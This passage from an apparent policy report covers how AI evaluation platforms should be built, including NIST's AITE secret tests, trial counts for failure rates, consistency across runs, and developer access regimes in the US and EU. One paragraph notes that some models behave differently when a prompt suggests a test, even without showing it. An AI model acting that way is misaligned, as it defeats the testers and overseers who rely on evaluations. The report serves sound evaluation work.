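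A platform should keep the transcripts of such studies, with the participants' consent, so that testers can put the same questions to each new model. Better answers would show when to repeat the study, though they would not prove that novices can now do the work. Standard task libraries and versioned testing infrastructure would make the study easier to repeat. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, lists both among emerging solutions.

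### Low-, medium- and high-compute versions

The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act would have agencies develop tests that need different amounts of computing. A low-compute version might use a tenth of the questions, allow one attempt at each and set the model's reasoning effort (the amount of computing it uses per answer) to the lowest level. A medium-compute version might use all the questions, several attempts and the product's usual setting. A high-compute version might give an agent the highest setting, many attempts and tools tuned for the task by the testers.

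The network treats it as an open question whether lower-compute versions are good practice. The answer probably depends on what testers want to conclude. Completing a dangerous task in the low-compute version shows that a model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might succeed with more time or more attempts. Testers can therefore use a low-compute misuse test to select a model for deeper testing, but they should not use it to clear the model.

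The benefits chatbot is different because claimants will get it at whatever setting the vendor sells, so a test at the highest setting would overstate how well it performs for them.

Before relying on a cheap version of any test, staff should run both it and the expensive version on the same models and count how many pass the cheap version but fail the expensive one.

### Secret test data in NIST's AITE

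A test on AITE, NIST's small working platform, begins with a data provider's dataset and task. The dataset must be original and inaccessible to others. In the early phases, NIST selects datasets for ease of integration and likely impact. A model provider submits a model that works with NIST's software interface. NIST runs the model on the secret data in its own environment, scores the answers and posts the result, so the model provider learns how its model compares with others without receiving the questions.

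The first three tests all involve images. In the quantum dot test, a model receives part of a diagram of electrical measurements and gives the probabilities that it shows two dots, one dot or none. In the genome test, the model receives a small region of the genome and decides whether a list of variants found there is entirely correct. In the public safety test, it receives three video frames and decides whether they show evidence of an event.

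By August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed one model, called "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better on all three tests. The last column below follows from the definitions of NIST's metrics, but NIST did not publish it.

| Test | Score | 95% confidence interval | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 0.27 | 0.24 to 0.30 | At most 0.22, if NIST averages over the three probabilities |
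| Genome variants | 0.561 | 0.549 to 0.572 | 0.50 |
| Public safety events | 0.069 | 0.031 to 0.104 | Depends on the weights |

The genome result is worse than random guessing. The metric averages the rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a list of variants, so a model that answered at random or always said yes would score about 0.5. With 10,000 trials, chance is unlikely to explain the result. The model may have consistently misread the images or misunderstood how to answer, so evaluators should read its answers before concluding that it can't do the task.

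On quantum dots, a model that always gave each possibility a one-third chance might have beaten the example model. That depends on how NIST calculates the error. If it adds the errors in the three probabilities instead of averaging them, guessing would give an error of up to 0.67, and the example model did much better than that. The public safety score may be less impressive than it looks, because a model that never reported any event would score 0.05 if the weight on missed events were 0.05. NIST could spare readers these calculations by printing a guessing score and a human score beside each result.

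AITE is in the first of four phases, in which NIST will accept a very limited number of further tests and models while it works out its procedures. It will accept a small number in the second phase, a large number in the third, and a growing number in the fourth. NIST has set no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on who takes part. It eventually aims to automate the whole programme, with its hundreds of planned tests. Automation on that scale would suit the core and many domain modules, but not expert review or studies of human users.

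Secret data also loses some of its value with use. A developer who submits 20 slightly different models and keeps the one that scores best has learned something about the hidden questions without seeing them. A platform should regularly replace some of the questions and limit how often each developer can submit. It also needs to control how it connects to models, because testing a model through the developer's online service means sending the questions to the developer.

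### Testing finished applications

In February 2025, IMDA and its foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to test products that organisations had already deployed. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that the pilot matched 17 of these organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places. The organisers thought most work on AI testing focused on model safety and neglected the reliability of complete applications.

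The benefits chatbot, for instance, might search the agency's documents, have a model write an answer and pass the answer through a filter. If the search returns last year's rules, the chatbot will misinform the claimant even with a perfect model. The agency needs an end-to-end score to decide whether to buy the chatbot, and the vendor needs a test of each part to find the fault.

The acceptable amount of error also depends on the application. AI Verify Foundation gives the example that people would tolerate fewer errors from a clinical product than from a customer service chatbot. A platform can use the same method to measure hallucination in both, but it should set a separate pass mark for each.

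The pilot's organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB). NIST plans to automate AITE fully, but its quantum dot test still relies on experts, who labelled the right answers in advance. An agency with a new application has no such labels and must pay experts to produce them.

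Singapore's evidence is more useful for designing tests than for estimating how often applications fail, because the pilot was small and organisations that agree to outside testing may be more careful than those that don't. The pilot led the organisers to open the Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025. It continues to connect builders and users of AI applications with testers, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

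### How a battery fails, and the remedies

Contamination occurs when a model has trained on the test questions or on very similar ones. Keeping the questions secret prevents much of this, but a platform also needs a way to detect leaks. Its staff can write new questions to the same specification and give both sets to models and people. If a model scores 90% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, while people find the two sets equally hard, the old questions have probably leaked.

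A test is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can identify the questions responsible by estimating how hard each one is and how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. In a common version, the information a question gives about a model is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. A question gives the most information when p is 50%, and only about 8% as much when p is 98%.

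In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this theory to biology tests and found that many tasks were no longer informative. A harder group of tasks still separated the models, and the models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks with a theoretical link to real-world risks. An average across all the tasks could hide those gains. The remedy is to report results on the hard tasks separately and add harder ones.

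A saturated test can still be useful for some purposes. If every chatbot on the market passes the benefits agency's test, the agency can choose the cheapest. A saturated misuse test is a bigger problem, because the platform can no longer use it to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, perhaps because the prompt was unclear or the model's safeguards blocked an answer. Testers can adjust the prompts and settings, but if they watch the final score as they do so, they may fit the prompts to the test. The network therefore suggests using separate questions for each stage, with two to five for exploration, typically 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. In a test of 600 questions, the reported result would rest on 120 to 180. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, since a large test needs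 a smaller share of its questions for tuning.

Testers should also compare early results with the developer's published scores. A large shortfall may mean that the company hosting the model has configured it badly or is serving a compressed version.

Automated graders make mistakes, and answer keys can contain errors too, so staff need to check both. The Princeton researchers found errors in the answer key of τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, that made some agents look overconfident when they were right. When they used only tasks they had verified, almost every agent's predictability score improved.

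If a language model does the grading, a technique called prediction-powered inference can correct its average error. Suppose the model marks 92% of 10,000 answers correct. Experts mark a random 300 of the same answers, and on those the model's figure is four percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 88%. The platform gets most of the benefit of a large test while paying experts for only 300 answers. The correction is uncertain, however, and the reported margin of error must include that uncertainty.

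Some models behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. The network advises testers to report any output that refers to being tested, and warns that a model may detect a test without any sign of this in its output. Using realistic tasks and comparing test results with the product's behaviour after release both help, but neither fully solves the problem.

### When a company supplies the test

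Few public bodies can write 600 expert chemistry questions, so companies will supply some of the tests. Scale AI developed DualChem, its chemistry benchmark, with CAISSI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop, experts selected the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, whereas earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests.

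Scale ran about 30 models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model. DualChem's accuracy scores are only indirect evidence of that gain. A novice may misunderstand a correct answer, or find the same answer with a search engine. A platform could use DualChem to decide which models need a study with human participants, but it should not report 67% accuracy as a measure of uplift.

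Scale also stands to benefit commercially if the government finds the benchmark useful. It builds testing infrastructure for public and private customers, and its head of policy told FedScoop it could easily build more benchmarks in any domain the government cares about. None of this makes DualChem a bad test. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy said the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

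A platform should put such a division of work in writing. The public body should define the construct before the supplier writes any questions. The supplier should disclose its owners, its investors and any customers whose models the test will cover. The contract should bar the supplier from selling the questions, or close copies of them, as training data. It should also let the platform correct or withdraw the test without the supplier's consent.

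The platform could commission perhaps a fifth of the questions from another source and never show them to the supplier. If models from the supplier's customers do much better on the supplier's questions than on the others, and rival models do not, the platform has a reason to investigate.

### Adding, revising and retiring tests

A new test should have a trial period before anyone bases a decision on it. During the trial, staff can run it on models they know to be strong or weak, have people take it, and check a sample of the answer key. They should also name the decision that the test will inform, so that the battery doesn't fill up with tests that interest researchers but are of no use to agencies.

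Revisions need version numbers. The network recommends changing the first number after a significant redesign, the second after an addition or adjustment, and the third after a bug fix. When the law changes the income limit for a benefit, for instance, staff must update the answer key and issue a new version of the chatbot test. If they only correct a mistake in the key, they can re-mark the model's stored answers without running it again.

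After redesigning a test, the platform should run the old and new versions on the same models for a while. If an unchanged model scores 80% on the old version and 65% on the new one, readers will know that the test became harder. Without this overlap, they might think that the next model to score 65% was worse than earlier models.

The platform should retire a test when its questions leak, its answer key is too faulty to repair or the decision it served no longer exists. Saturation is a reason to retire a test that ranks models, but not necessarily one that checks a minimum standard. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publicly lists its "legacy evaluations" in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, including once-prominent tests such as MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. It moved the original version of CritPt to that list and now uses the hard subset of a second version in its main index.

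A public platform has to keep retired tests longer than a private firm might, because a company may challenge a decision based on one. It can also publish the old questions if they contain nothing dangerous or confidential. Researchers could then check whether the tests measured what the platform said they did.

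## How much testing a decision needs

Suppose the benefits chatbot answers 162 of 180 test questions correctly, or 90%, while the agency's experienced staff get 88%. The 180 questions are only a sample of what claimants might ask, and the 95% confidence interval for the chatbot's accuracy runs from about 85% to 94%. (The method for calculating such an interval captures the true value in 95% of tests.) So the chatbot may well be worse than the staff, despite its higher score. A rival product that scored 87% got only about five more questions wrong, so its vendor would have good grounds to challenge a purchase based on the scores alone.

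Very small tests leave a wide range of possible success rates. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a guide for US Army statisticians, gives the example of a client whose experiment succeeded in three of six runs. The client can be 90% confident only that the true success rate is between 15% and 85%.

### Accuracy on the test and on similar questions

NIST AI 800-3, statistical guidance that NIST published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The benefits agency needs to know generalized accuracy, because few claimants will ask the exact questions in the test.

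Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different error ranges. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty is that the model may answer the same question differently next time, so testers can make the range very narrow by rerunning the test. For generalized accuracy, testers must also allow for luck in which questions they chose, so reruns narrow the range less. If the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question, five runs of 180 questions provide no more information than one run. If each answer has an independent 90% chance of being correct, five runs provide as much information as 900 different questions.

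To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full text of NIST AI 800-3, propose generalized linear mixed models. Other fields use these routinely, but few AI evaluators do. In its simplest form, such a model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the chance that an AI model answers a question correctly, a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. If ability and difficulty are equal, p is 50%. If ability is higher by 2, p is 88%. Statisticians estimate both from everyone's answers and usually treat the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. They can then work out how the AI model would do on new questions from the same curve.

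Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Its accuracy estimates were similar to those from simpler methods, but its error ranges differed. NIST's *New Report* illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave ranges that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy, and valid but wider than necessary for generalized accuracy. Running each question several times narrowed these ranges, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A leaderboard can therefore rank two products correctly on its own questions without giving a buyer evidence that the higher-ranked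 one would do better on similar questions.

The mixed model also separates errors that recur on particular questions from errors that come and go when the same question is repeated. A group of AI models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and the other about logical fallacies. On the tables task, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, and their performance varied more between questions than on the fallacies task. Errors that recur on particular questions are easier to manage, like those of the chatbot that always fails on self-employment.

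The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, though NIST points out that evaluators can check some of them. A platform that expects a legal challenge could also report the simple range. If both ranges support the same decision, the company has little to gain from disputing the mixed model.

### How many clean trials

For serious errors, an agency may want to set a maximum rate. Suppose it will accept a chatbot only if the chatbot tells fewer than 1% of eligible people that they don't qualify. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For a bound of 1%, n is ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or 298.1, so the chatbot must complete 299 trials without a failure. If the agency allows one failure, it needs 473 trials.

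| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If a test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact calculation to publicly available safety benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, so a model that refuses them all has a failure rate below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still refuse all 520 in 59% of tests. If a developer reports only that testers "observed no harmful outputs," readers cannot tell which failure rates the test could have detected.

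A strict test also rejects many good products. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the agency's limit, has only a 22% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. Allowing one failure in 473 trials raises its chance to 32%. Weapons buyers have the same problem. STAT T&amp;E COE (2013), a US military centre for test statistics, describes an imaginary drone that must average at least 100 hours between failures. A test of 300 hours with one failure allowed gives 80% confidence that a drone that passes meets this requirement, but a drone twice as reliable as required would pass only about 56% of the time. Agencies that want to reject bad products without rejecting many good ones must pay for longer tests.

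The choice of formula can affect the number of trials needed even more than the choice of limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI for regulators, uses a cautious formula, Hoeffding's inequality. For the 1% limit, it would require 14,979 clean trials, while the exact calculation requires 299. The paper acknowledges that such caution could make developers retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. A platform can use the exact calculation for simple pass/fail trials, so it has little reason to run fifty times as many.

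A 95% confidence level also does not suit every decision. Kaur would set the standard according to how bad each mistake would be. For example, a regulator who thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and who considers releasing the worse model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, would need 915 trials without a failure before releasing the model.

### Related questions

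These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but designers often write one question and produce several variants. If the chatbot misapplies the rule on savings, it will probably get every variant of a question about savings wrong. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With five variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the test needs 897 trials instead of 299. Kaur notes that this is an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly where it is large. Writing 299 unrelated questions may take less work than running the extra trials or modelling the correlation.

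The platform also has to state what it counted, such as prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which said that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Because the published figure counts prompts, readers can't use it to calculate the share of responses that were harmful, even though responses are what users receive.

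### Resubmission, fixed thresholds and borderline results

A chatbot that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test by luck. If its vendor submits it five times and the platform uses new questions each time, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Without cheating, the vendor can keep resubmitting the chatbot until it passes, then show buyers only that result.

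The platform should count every attempt, including those under a new name or a minor version number, and report the total with any pass. A vendor that has repaired a real fault deserves another test, but it should state what it changed and be tested on new questions. The platform can also make each attempt harder to pass by luck. To keep the overall chance of a lucky pass near 5% across five attempts, it must limit the chance to 1% on each, which takes 459 trials without a failure.

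Choosing the best of several runs inflates results in the same way. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in simulated workdays with colleagues played by other AI models. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run but 84.0% when one success in three runs was enough. Before seeing the scores, testers must decide how many attempts will count.

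They should also set the threshold then. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test of an automated evaluator that wrongly admitted none of 20 components, which put the upper bound on its error rate at 13.9%. The evaluator passed because the researchers had set a tolerance of 20% in advance, but it would have failed with a tolerance of 10%.

*CORE-RL* (2026) points out that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit, and suggests adding trials only while the product can still pass. The platform has to plan any extension before testing starts. Suppose the chatbot fails once in 299 trials and the agency, which had required no failures, extends the test to 473 trials and allows the one failure. Either rule alone keeps the chance of passing a product that fails 1% of the time just under 5%, but offering both raises it to about 7.6%. A plan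 that passes the chatbot after 368 clean trials, or after one failure in the first 368 and 129 more clean trials, keeps the chance just under 5%.

Some results will be inconclusive, and the rules should state what happens then. If the chatbot fails five times in 299 trials, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 3.9%. A buyer can reject the chatbot because the vendor has not shown that the rate is below 1%. A regulator who must prove that the rate is above 1% before imposing a penalty cannot yet do so.

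### Consistency across runs and wordings

Two claimants with identical circumstances should get the same answer. An average accuracy of 90% doesn't show whether they will, so the platform needs to measure consistency separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task five times and score consistency as (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

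The published version of the Princeton study behind the comment to NIST covers 15 models released up to mid-2026. The newer models did not change the main finding that accuracy had improved much more than reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

Other recent tests of agents mostly agree:

- In CoworkerBench, the best agent solved only 50.0% of tasks in all three runs. In one task, it had to wait for a manager's approval before offering an advertiser a new slot. It waited in one run and made the offer too early in the other two.
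- *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that 24 tasks passed at least once in five runs, but only 12 passed every time. The average score barely moved, because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others.
- *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that coding agents' scores were two to three times lower when all three runs had to succeed than when one success was enough.
- *cua-speedrun* (2026) is an exception. OpenAI's Astra, at low effort, got full credit on 42 of 50 computer tasks in all five runs and never got it on another six.

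CoworkerBench probably understates how well agents do ordinary office work, because it includes only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. Some of the variation also came from the simulated colleagues, whose wording was mostly unscripted. But the range of results across these studies is a good reason to measure each product rather than assume that agents are unreliable.

Rerunning identical questions can miss variation caused by wording. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three models 150 tasks that required them to call software tools. With the models' randomness set to its minimum, ten reruns changed the result on at most 2.7% of tasks. Four harmless rewordings hardly changed average accuracy, but they did change which tasks passed. Chen and colleagues report 11 to 58 times as much variation from rewording as from rerunning.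 They seem to have compared changes on single tasks with changes in whole-test averages, so that ratio is probably too high. Their figures imply that any two wordings gave different results on about 4% of tasks at most. At that rate, an agency that answers 10,000 questions a week could still give hundreds of answers that depend on phrasing.

Claimants also ask the same kind of question with different facts. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ten versions of each of 33 types of office task, changing only details such as names and records. One kind of agent solved at least one version of 33% to 55% of the task types, depending on the model, but never all ten versions of any type. The benefits agency could likewise test the same rule with different claimant incomes.

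Adding test questions fixes only some kinds of unreliability. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied mixed-effects models to 22 agent benchmarks and included terms for the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, rankings of complete systems had a reliability of at least 0.93. Rankings of the underlying models had a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84, because some models did better with one scaffold than another. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10. A buyer should therefore test the finished product with its own scaffold, while a platform that ranks models needs to test them with several scaffolds.

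A practical minimum is to run each question five times, add a few rewordings and report three figures: average accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly every time, and the share whose result changed with the wording. A system that answers one question correctly five times could still have a failure rate as high as 45% on that question, so the figures become informative only across many questions. They also describe repeatability within one laboratory, and another laboratory may get different results.

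### Rare severe harms and conditions outside the test

A chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a week and makes a certain error once in 10,000 answers would make it about 52 times a year. If the error stopped someone's only income, the agency would care a great deal. Yet the chatbot would have a 97% chance of passing a test that required 299 trials without an error. Kaur calculates that ruling out an error rate of one in 100,000 would take nearly 300,000 error-free trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the number at about three billion for a rate of one in a billion.

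Averages are particularly misleading for agents because most of their failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic (*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, 2026). Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. A platform should likewise report severe failures separately and describe each one.

Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts by looking for the failure. In an illustration by Kaur, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. But someone has to establish the 90% by trying the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur found that laboratories almost never report this. The 10% is even harder to estimate. For some harms, an engineering limit is better than any test. If the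 chatbot cannot stop a payment, the agency doesn't need to estimate how often the chatbot would stop one by mistake.

Sample-size formulas also apply only to conditions like those in the test. A chatbot could pass 10,000 trials in English and still fail most questions in Spanish, and the calculated bound would not reflect those failures. Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Attackers' requests may be more like the benchmark prompts, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of such requests that could be used to check.

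The agency can reduce this problem by drawing test questions at random from recent claims, though next year's rules and claimants will differ. In March 2026, NIST staff described a growing need to monitor AI systems in real use as well as evaluate them before release. Agency staff could check a random sample of the chatbot's live answers each week. If they found no serious errors in 299 answers, they would have the same 1% bound for the questions claimants were actually asking.

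## Access to models and the testing environment

Testers can draw conclusions only about the version of a model they can use, so the access a developer grants limits what a platform can report.

### What each level of access can show

| What testers get | What the results can support | What they can't support |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface, with its filters and usage limits | How the product treats its users today | That the model lacks a dangerous ability |
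| A deeper interface, with logs of the model's reasoning, word probabilities and filter responses | Why the model failed or refused, and more precise scores | That no unusual prompt would bring out something worse |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What someone could do with the model after defeating its safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to defeat |
| The weights, or equivalent access to the model's internals, and internal documents | The best estimate of the model's upper limit, and a check on the developer's own claims | That a dangerous ability is certainly absent, or that the product suits a buyer |

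Evaluators usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, they send prompts and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view and lets testers retrain the model however they like. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count versions with the safeguards removed as black-box, because testers still see only text. "Black-box access" in a developer's report could therefore mean an ordinary account or a model without safeguards, and the platform should record which.

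Access to a model's word probabilities makes small tests more precise. Suppose a question has a one-word answer and the model gives the right word a probability of 0.9. A tester with grey-box access can read that figure from a single run, while a tester without it has to estimate it from repeated runs, with a standard error of 0.03 even after 100 runs. The advantage shrinks when a model reasons at length before answering, because the probability of the final word then depends on the preceding reasoning.

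Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the tester's own examples, helps show whether a model that fails a task lacks the ability or has it but doesn't use it. If brief fine-tuning raises the score from 10% to 70%, the model probably had most of the ability already. But the examples might have taught it something new, so testers should leave the test answers out of them.

Some facts are only in the developer's documents. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, may show that the model declined a question because it was instructed to. Full records of the developer's own tests may show that it published only the results it got with the safeguards on. A yes-or-no assurance from the developer is a weaker substitute. OpenAI once assured METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR could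 not check this.

Charnock and colleagues would match the level of access to the stakes. Black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access for a release with a large jump in capability. They would reserve white-box access for a step change, or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. The benefits agency needs only the finished chatbot and a log of the documents it retrieved for each answer. If the agency also demanded the weights, it would have to pay to protect them and would learn almost nothing more about wrong answers on eligibility.

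### The case for deep access, and the objections

Shallow tests can miss dangerous capabilities. In research reviewed by Charnock and colleagues, methods that alter a model's internals uncovered some that prompting missed entirely. Deeper access also makes testers less likely to overstate risks, because they know more about the model, and makes it harder for a company to show outsiders only its best runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a framework for third-party assessment, likewise calls for "deep, secure, and timely access".

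Developers have good reasons to hesitate to give testers access, including the risk of exposing trade secrets. Someone with enough of a model's word probabilities can work out details of its size and architecture, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to scrutinise the US government's confidentiality terms before handing over unreleased models. The usual reply is that testers can work at the developer's office, or through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every action add further protection.

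These measures protect against the disclosure of trade secrets better than against theft. A non-disclosure agreement may deter a consultant who could lose their career, but it won't deter a foreign intelligence service. Stolen weights can't be recalled, and a stolen version without safeguards would be more dangerous than the product on sale. A platform should therefore take custody of weights only when it can't get the same evidence through an interface or on the developer's premises. Those forms of access are probably enough for most tests.

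The remaining objection is the burden on the developer's engineers, who have to set up and supervise the access, often in the weeks before a launch, when they have the least time. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single liaison officer, which would save time on negotiation but would not shorten the tests. They conclude that the benefits "might" outweigh the costs, partly because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. But companies have mostly volunteered for short assessments with limited access, which weakens that argument.

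### Voluntary agreements in the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to let the US testing centre examine their models, under agreements made with the Biden administration around 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had already renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the new administration's directives. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

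These agreements let the centre test models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This is deeper access than most outside evaluators get. However, NIST's announcement includes no minimum access period or commitment to supply internal documents, and developers have no legal duty to continue the arrangement.

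Executive Order 14409 adds a second voluntary route, a 30-day window for covered frontier models. The framework is secret, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it from the accounts of people briefed on White House meetings on 4 August. A developer gives the government a model as close as possible to the release version. The government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs who does. Officials from several agencies review the model. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that the framework is supposed to set terms for confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and non-disclosure.

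Asking for a nearly finished model makes sense because results for an early version may not hold for the one on sale, but it leaves the developer little time to fix whatever the agencies find. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. The longest US window, 30 calendar days, contains about 21 business days, so it barely meets that minimum. In practice, outside evaluators have had less time than either, with only a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien urge agencies to use the whole window and want developers to say beforehand how they will act on the findings.

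The closest thing to a public example came before the framework was complete. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of to everyone as it had planned. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the restriction lasted about 12 days. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government had vetted the first recipients.

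The window may not cover two kinds of model. The first is open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios reported that the framework excluded them, but nine days later PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed reports that the White House was preparing to include them. A platform can examine an open model's weights without permission after release, but by then it is too late to stop others from downloading them. The second kind is models that a company uses internally and never intends to release. Rosen and O'Brien argued in June that the government should include these too, and OpenAI's accident in July strengthened their case.

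Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but smaller developers have to prepare for a process they can't read about. The administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

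### Compelled access in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives authorities legal powers to demand access, with different rules for models and for high-risk systems.

Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate Union-wide risks. It can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. The article does not mention model weights by name, so a developer could dispute whether the quoted phrase covers them.

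Article 74 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. National market surveillance authorities get full access, remotely where appropriate, to the documentation and to the provider's training, validation and testing datasets. They can get source code only if they show that they need it to assess conformity, and that tests based on the data and documents have failed to settle the matter or can't. An authority should therefore keep a record of those tests, because the provider may otherwise refuse the request for code as premature.

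Both articles suit an investigation better than a routine test before release. The Commission can't easily show that documents are insufficient until it has requested and read them, and that may take longer than the whole US window. But it can still use these powers if cooperation fails, and they make a voluntary offer of access more likely.

### When a developer refuses

The US order contains no penalty for refusing. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary cooperation to test models before release.

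Meta's case shows how effective informal pressure can be. In June, Reuters relayed a New York Times report that Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement to share its models and that the administration was pressing it to submit them. The next day, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the company hoped to sign soon. In August, Meta attended the White House meeting. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September Meta joined five other companies in a White House commitment that includes independent audits.

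In June, the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after suspicions that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). This probably added to the pressure on other AI developers, although the restrictions were not a punishment for refusing a test.

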